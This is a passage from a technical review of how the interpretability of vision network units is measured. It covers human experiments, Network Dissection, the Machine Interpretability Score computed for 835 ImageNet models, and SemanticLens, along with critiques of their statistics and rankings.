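Fine-tuning raised localizability by 15.6 points, to the level of ViT-B, and the difference is significant after accounting for variation between participants and images. This is hard to reconcile with the six-model study, which found no link between fine judgments and interpretability and proposed coarse judgments as the target. Adding just the fine-tuned network to the six changes the correlation between localizability and the match with NIGHTS from −0.41 to about +0.37.

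The two results are compatible if locality is what makes features easier to understand. Colin and colleagues describe the features of the fine-tuned network as much more confined to small regions, and as visually poorer. Fine-tuning on human judgments might then help people only because it makes features more local. The only experimental evidence is for the kind of alignment that showed no correlation, because no one has yet tested a network fine-tuned on coarse judgments in this way.

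The workshop paper also brings back the possibility of a trade-off between accuracy and localizability. The fine-tuned network lost 7 points of accuracy, and including it strengthens the negative correlation between the two from −0.48 to about −0.61. Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) note on the project page for *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?* that such fine-tuning often reduces performance on standard image classification, although it improves performance on several other tasks. Since participants only clicked, we don't know whether they could also describe the fine-tuned network's features better, or whether a small, visually poor feature is merely easier to find.

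## Automatic measures applied to hundreds of models

Experiments with people cover about twenty networks in total, too few to separate the effect of size from the effects of age, architecture and training recipe. Software that estimates how well people would understand a unit can be run on hundreds of networks, which could be enough if its estimates are accurate.

### Matching units to labelled concepts

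Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, did without participants by using pictures that people had already labelled. Their collection, Broden, covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes, and most of the labels mark exact regions of a picture. For each unit of a convolutional layer, the method

1. finds the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the whole collection,
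2. enlarges the activation grid to the size of the picture and marks the region above the threshold,
3. computes how well this region overlaps with the labelled region of every concept,
4. and counts the unit as a detector of its best-matching concept if the overlap exceeds 0.04.

A layer's score is the number of different concepts it detects, so five units that detect dogs count once.

The automatic labels are only partly reliable. Raters saw the 15 image patches that most activated each unit of an AlexNet trained on scenes, and judged whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. These figures cover only the units that people had found interpretable.

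### Network Dissection's ranking and the human scores

Bau and colleagues ranked ResNet first, then VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, by the number of concepts detected in the last convolutional layer. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* later placed DenseNet second. The later human scores don't support this order. GoogLeNet ranked near the bottom in 2017, but none of the other eight networks in the nine-model experiment, which included a ResNet and a DenseNet, scored higher.

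The main reason is probably that the method counts distinct concepts, and a wide layer has more chances to detect a new one. ResNet-152, the version tested, has 2,048 channels in its last block, while VGG16 has 512. The 2017 extension acknowledges that the count may favour large networks. Dividing the count by the number of units puts VGG first, but this correction favours narrow layers. With only 1,197 concepts to find, a layer of 2,048 units can never score above about 58%, while a layer of 512 could reach 100%. The interpretability score has neither problem because it is an average over units.

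The same difficulty affects the evidence on width. Widening the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet from 256 to 768 units gave many more concepts their own units, as the superposition argument predicts, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few. We can't tell from this whether a typical unit became clearer.

Training made a large difference too. Networks trained on scenes detected more concepts than networks trained on ImageNet, perhaps because a scene contains many objects and because Broden includes 468 scene labels. Self-supervised AlexNets had many texture detectors and few object detectors, and one that learned to colour grey photographs had almost no colour detectors. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch to write captions had many object detectors. Batch normalization considerably lowered the number of concepts detected.

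Three AlexNets that differed only in their random starting weights detected similar numbers of concepts. This is some evidence that variation between training runs is small, a question the nine-model experiment could not test.

Network Dissection was built for convolutional networks, so *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) had to arrange a vision transformer's patch values in a grid before applying the method.

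### Replacing the participant with a similarity model

The Machine Interpretability Score, which Zimmermann and colleagues published in 2024, keeps the two-image choice task and replaces the person. It uses DreamSim, a model that estimates how alike two pictures look to people. For a query image $q$ and a set $E$ of nine reference images, the average similarity is

$$s(q, E) = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{e \in E} \text{sim}(q, e)$$

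Let $E^+$ be the strongly exciting references and $E^-$ the least exciting ones. The difference

$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$$

is high if the query image looks more like the strongly exciting references. With $q^+$ as the correct query image and $q^-$ as the wrong one, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)}{\alpha}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

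and the unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials. The only fitted parameter is $\alpha = 0.16$, which the researchers chose so that the scores match the range of human scores on 5% of the units in IMI.

The paper multiplies by $\alpha$ instead of dividing. If the similarities are plain cosines between −1 and 1, the researchers can't have computed $p$ this way, because the difference would be at most 4 and $p$ at most $\sigma(0.64) \approx 0.65$, but they report scores of 0.99.

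For the unit that responds to feathers, the query images might be a heron and a brick wall. If the heron has an average similarity of 0.50 to the strongly exciting references and 0.25 to the least exciting ones, its $\Delta$ is 0.25. If the wall's averages are 0.25 and 0.35, its $\Delta$ is −0.10. These values give $p = \sigma(0.35/0.16) \approx 0.90$.

Rearranging the numerator shows how the score includes elimination:

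$$\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-) = \big[s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^-, E^+)\big] + \big[s(q^-, E^-) - s(q^+, E^-)\big]$$

The first bracket measures how much better the correct image fits the strongly exciting references (0.25 in the example), and the second measures how much better the wrong image fits the least exciting ones (0.10). If the strongly exciting references had no common theme, the first bracket would be near zero, but the unit would still score $\sigma(0.10/0.16) \approx 0.65$.

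The two brackets also have equal weight, so swapping a unit's top and bottom images doesn't change the score. A unit with a clear theme only at the bottom of its range can therefore score as high as one with a clear theme at the top. Computing the score from the first bracket alone, with $\alpha$ refitted, would remove the shortcut and need no participants.

### How well the score matches people

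Across 14 experimental conditions, the score's correlation with the human scores is 0.98 (0.94 for ranks). This is weaker evidence about models than it seems, because much of the spread comes from task difficulty. The conditions are apparently the nine models on easy trials and five harder versions of the task on two ResNets, and people's scores dropped sharply on the harder trials.

Suppose the nine easy averages varied by 2 points around the same value and the five harder ones were 14 points lower. A measure that reflected only difficulty, and gave all nine models the same score, would have a correlation of about 0.96. Its rank correlation would be only about 0.83, or slightly higher if it also ordered the harder levels. The observed rank correlation of 0.94 suggests that the score carries some information about the order of the models.

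Two older similarity models, LPIPS and DISTS, support this reading. When they replace DreamSim, the correlation across conditions is just as high (0.98 and 0.99), but the correlation across single units falls from 0.80 to about 0.5 with LPIPS and 0.70 with DISTS. Comparing conditions is therefore too easy a test to separate a good measure from a mediocre one. Comparing single units is much harder, and DreamSim's 0.80 is close to the limit of 0.82 set by noise in the human answers.

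The researchers also tested whether the automatic scores could predict how well people would understand units not yet shown to anyone. From these units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 with the highest scores in each network and the 42 with the lowest. The predicted averages were 0.99 for the easiest units, and 0.63 and 0.59 for the hardest. Then 236 participants on Mechanical Turk did the usual task. They did best on the units predicted to be easiest, worse on randomly chosen ones and worst on those predicted to be hardest, with scores close to the predicted values.

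This is good evidence that the score can sort the units of one network. The correlation of 0.85 on the new data adds little evidence, because choosing only extreme units raises a correlation. The test also covers only two networks, so it provides little evidence about whether the score ranks different architectures correctly.

### Scores for 835 models

Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units from 835 networks, including the nine that people had judged. Nearly all the networks came from the timm library. The scoring took about 1,000 hours on graphics cards, and they estimate that the same experiment with people would cost more than a billion dollars.

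Average scores run from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet at the top. In the plot of all the networks, the nine earlier models rank as follows, from lowest to highest: CLIP ViT-B, ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B, DenseNet-201, the adversarially trained ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, ResNet-50, CLIP ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet. CLIP ViT-B scores lower than the ordinary ViT-B, but CLIP ResNet-50 scores higher than the ordinary ResNet-50, so captions and more data have no consistent effect here either.

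Networks that classify ImageNet photographs more accurately tend to have lower scores. The plot gives a correlation of −0.54 (−0.59 for ranks), while the text gives −0.5 and −0.55. Accuracy therefore accounts for 25% to 30% of the variation between networks. In Network Dissection, by contrast, networks with more object detectors also had features that worked better for recognizing actions. That correlation came partly from a difference between two clusters, supervised and self-supervised networks, and it used the count that favours wide layers.

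The decline is not inevitable. The researchers list the networks that no other network beats on both accuracy and interpretability. The table shows six of them. Two others have scores that must be misprints (0.985 and 0.39).

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Machine Interpretability Score |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.2% | 0.908 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.0% | 0.904 |
| ResNet-50 with group normalization | 81.2% | 0.901 |
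| EVA-02 small, a transformer | 85.7% | 0.890 |
| ViT-B with 8-pixel patches | 85.8% | 0.871 |
| CAFormer-B36 | 88.1% | 0.864 |

EVA-02 small is 16.5 points more accurate than GoogLeNet and scores only 0.018 lower, a difference of about 2 points on the human scale. An experiment the size of the nine-model study would almost certainly not detect such a small gap. So some accurate networks have fairly clear units, but accurate networks have somewhat less clear units on average.

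The paper relates the score to accuracy but not to the number of parameters, although the counts are available from the library. The list includes ConvNeXt-XL, which has about four times as many parameters as ConvNeXt-B, but nothing close in size to the transformer with 22 billion. The 835 networks are also not independent, because many are versions of the same design. More accurate networks also tend to have newer training recipes, more training data and different building blocks, and the correlation alone can't show which of these lowers the score.

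### Layer type, depth and width

Among the common layer types, linear layers score highest, followed by convolutions, batch normalization and layer normalization. The differences are small but statistically significant, and they could explain part of the decline in scores with accuracy, since many recent networks use layer normalization. According to a caption, the transformer units come only from linear layers "in each attention head", but the nine-model study describes feed-forward layers, so it is unclear which transformer units these scores cover.

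Scores also change with a layer's position. They start high, fall over the first fifth of the network, rise steadily and drop again in the last tenth. For convolutions and linear layers, the paper's main plot gives a correlation of 0.85 between depth and score across the averages of 30 groups of layers, but the correlation across single layers is only about 0.4.

Wider layers tend to score higher, with a correlation of 0.94 across five group averages but only 0.26 across single layers. Relative width therefore explains about 7% of the variation among convolutional and linear layers, and it explains almost none among batch normalization layers.

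Zimmermann and colleagues see this as a hint that widening a network, rather than adding layers, could make it more interpretable. The evidence is indirect because they measured width relative to other layers of the same network, and in convolutional networks the wider layers are usually also the later ones. The closest comparison between networks of different widths is still WideResNet-50 against ResNet-50, and the wider network has no advantage in the automatic scores either.

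### The tail of hard units

The best units are about equally clear in all the networks, with the 95th percentile of unit scores near 0.95. The 5th percentile varies much more across networks than the average does. In the networks whose units differ most, the scores form two groups. The larger group has scores like those of an ordinary network, and the smaller one lies just above 0.5, where the reference images hardly help.

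A small calculation shows how much such a group matters. Suppose the clear units of every network average 0.88 and the hard ones 0.55. A network with no hard units scores 0.88. For a score of 0.81, the share of hard units has to be

$$\frac{0.88 - 0.81}{0.88 - 0.55} \approx 21\%$$

so a network near the bottom of the ranking could have mostly units as clear as anyone else's. The choice of network would then matter mainly to someone who has to account for every unit.

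The four networks with the widest spread are three ResMLPs and a gMixer. These designs mix information between patches with linear layers instead of convolutions or attention. Most of the researchers' examples of hard units come from these mixing layers. None of the nine models that people judged belongs to this family, so nobody has checked whether people find these units as hard as the score predicts.

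A layer with hard units may also become easier to understand in another basis. In a ResNet-50 layer whose channels averaged 0.854, the directions of a sparse autoencoder scored up to 0.922. In a GoogLeNet layer whose channels averaged 0.912, autoencoder directions scored about 0.90 to 0.92. The 6-point gap between the two layers' channels nearly disappeared on the learned directions. This comparison covers only one layer from each network, but it fits the idea that ResNet-50 has recognizable features that its channels mix.

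The researchers also rescored the networks with query images from the 2nd and 98th percentiles of each unit's activations. This extends the harder trials to all the networks, using the score instead of participants. GoogLeNet still scores highest of the nine, and ConvNeXt-B and the two transformers still score lowest. Only the top and bottom of the ranking seem stable, since ResNet-50 drops from third to sixth and its adversarially trained version rises from fifth to third.

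### What happens during training

In the ResNet-50 that Zimmermann and colleagues trained themselves, the score was above chance before training, peaked after the first epoch, and then declined while accuracy kept improving. The architecture and data stayed the same, so differences in them can't explain the decline. Later layers accounted for most of the rise in the first epoch, and the earliest layers did not improve.

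The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as those for colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to recognize. Exemplars for some of the units whose scores fell most fit this account, showing easily recognizable features after the first epoch and less clear-cut ones at the end.

Before training, the network's units seem to depend mostly on colour. Their top images can still look alike, as with the cluster directions in untrained networks, so a high score doesn't show that a unit is useful. People have not judged the network after its first epoch, so its peak is a prediction too.

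### How much the ranking can support

The similarity model, DreamSim, could be biased toward some networks. It combines several vision networks, some with CLIP-style training, and was fine-tuned on people's similarity judgments. If a CLIP-style network groups pictures much as DreamSim does, DreamSim might score its units as more coherent than people would. The nine models show no consistent sign of this, because one CLIP-style network ranks second and the other last. Rescoring all 835 models with DISTS, which relies on a VGG16 trained on ImageNet labels, would be a better test.

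The human check covers nine networks, and the other 826 scores are reliable only if the same relationship holds for designs that people never saw. The scores are so close together that small errors can change a network's rank considerably. If 600 of the networks were spread evenly over 4 points, an error of 1 point would move a network past about 150 others. The ranking is good evidence that no network in the collection is much clearer than GoogLeNet, but weak evidence about which of two networks in the middle is clearer.

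The collection is also limited to networks that, according to the paper, had at least their final training on ImageNet. The ranking therefore doesn't cover foundation models such as DINOv2 in their original form, which did worst when people had to point and describe.

Zimmermann and colleagues hope that developers will eventually train networks to score well, but they warn that a network could reach a high score while its decisions remain as hard to understand as before. Training for the score would also encourage units whose images merely look alike, so any gain would need a new test on people.

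### SemanticLens

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, also score units without participants. They collect the images that activate a unit most, crop each one to the part that matters for the activation, and pass the crops through a model such as CLIP. From the resulting vectors they compute measures of clarity, polysemanticity and redundancy (whether several units do the same job), which they use to study how architecture and training affect interpretability.

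These measures could easily rank networks differently from the Machine Interpretability Score. They use only the pictures that excite a unit most, so elimination cannot raise them. The two-image choice task also doesn't measure redundancy, so ten identical units would each get a perfect score. Comparing architectures is complicated because the cropping method does not work for transformers, where Dreyer and colleagues approximate it with enlarged activation maps.

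Agreement between the two approaches would be weaker confirmation than it seems, because both use models with CLIP-style training to judge pictures. Applying the clarity and polysemanticity measures to the units in IMI would be more informative, since people's answers for those units already exist.
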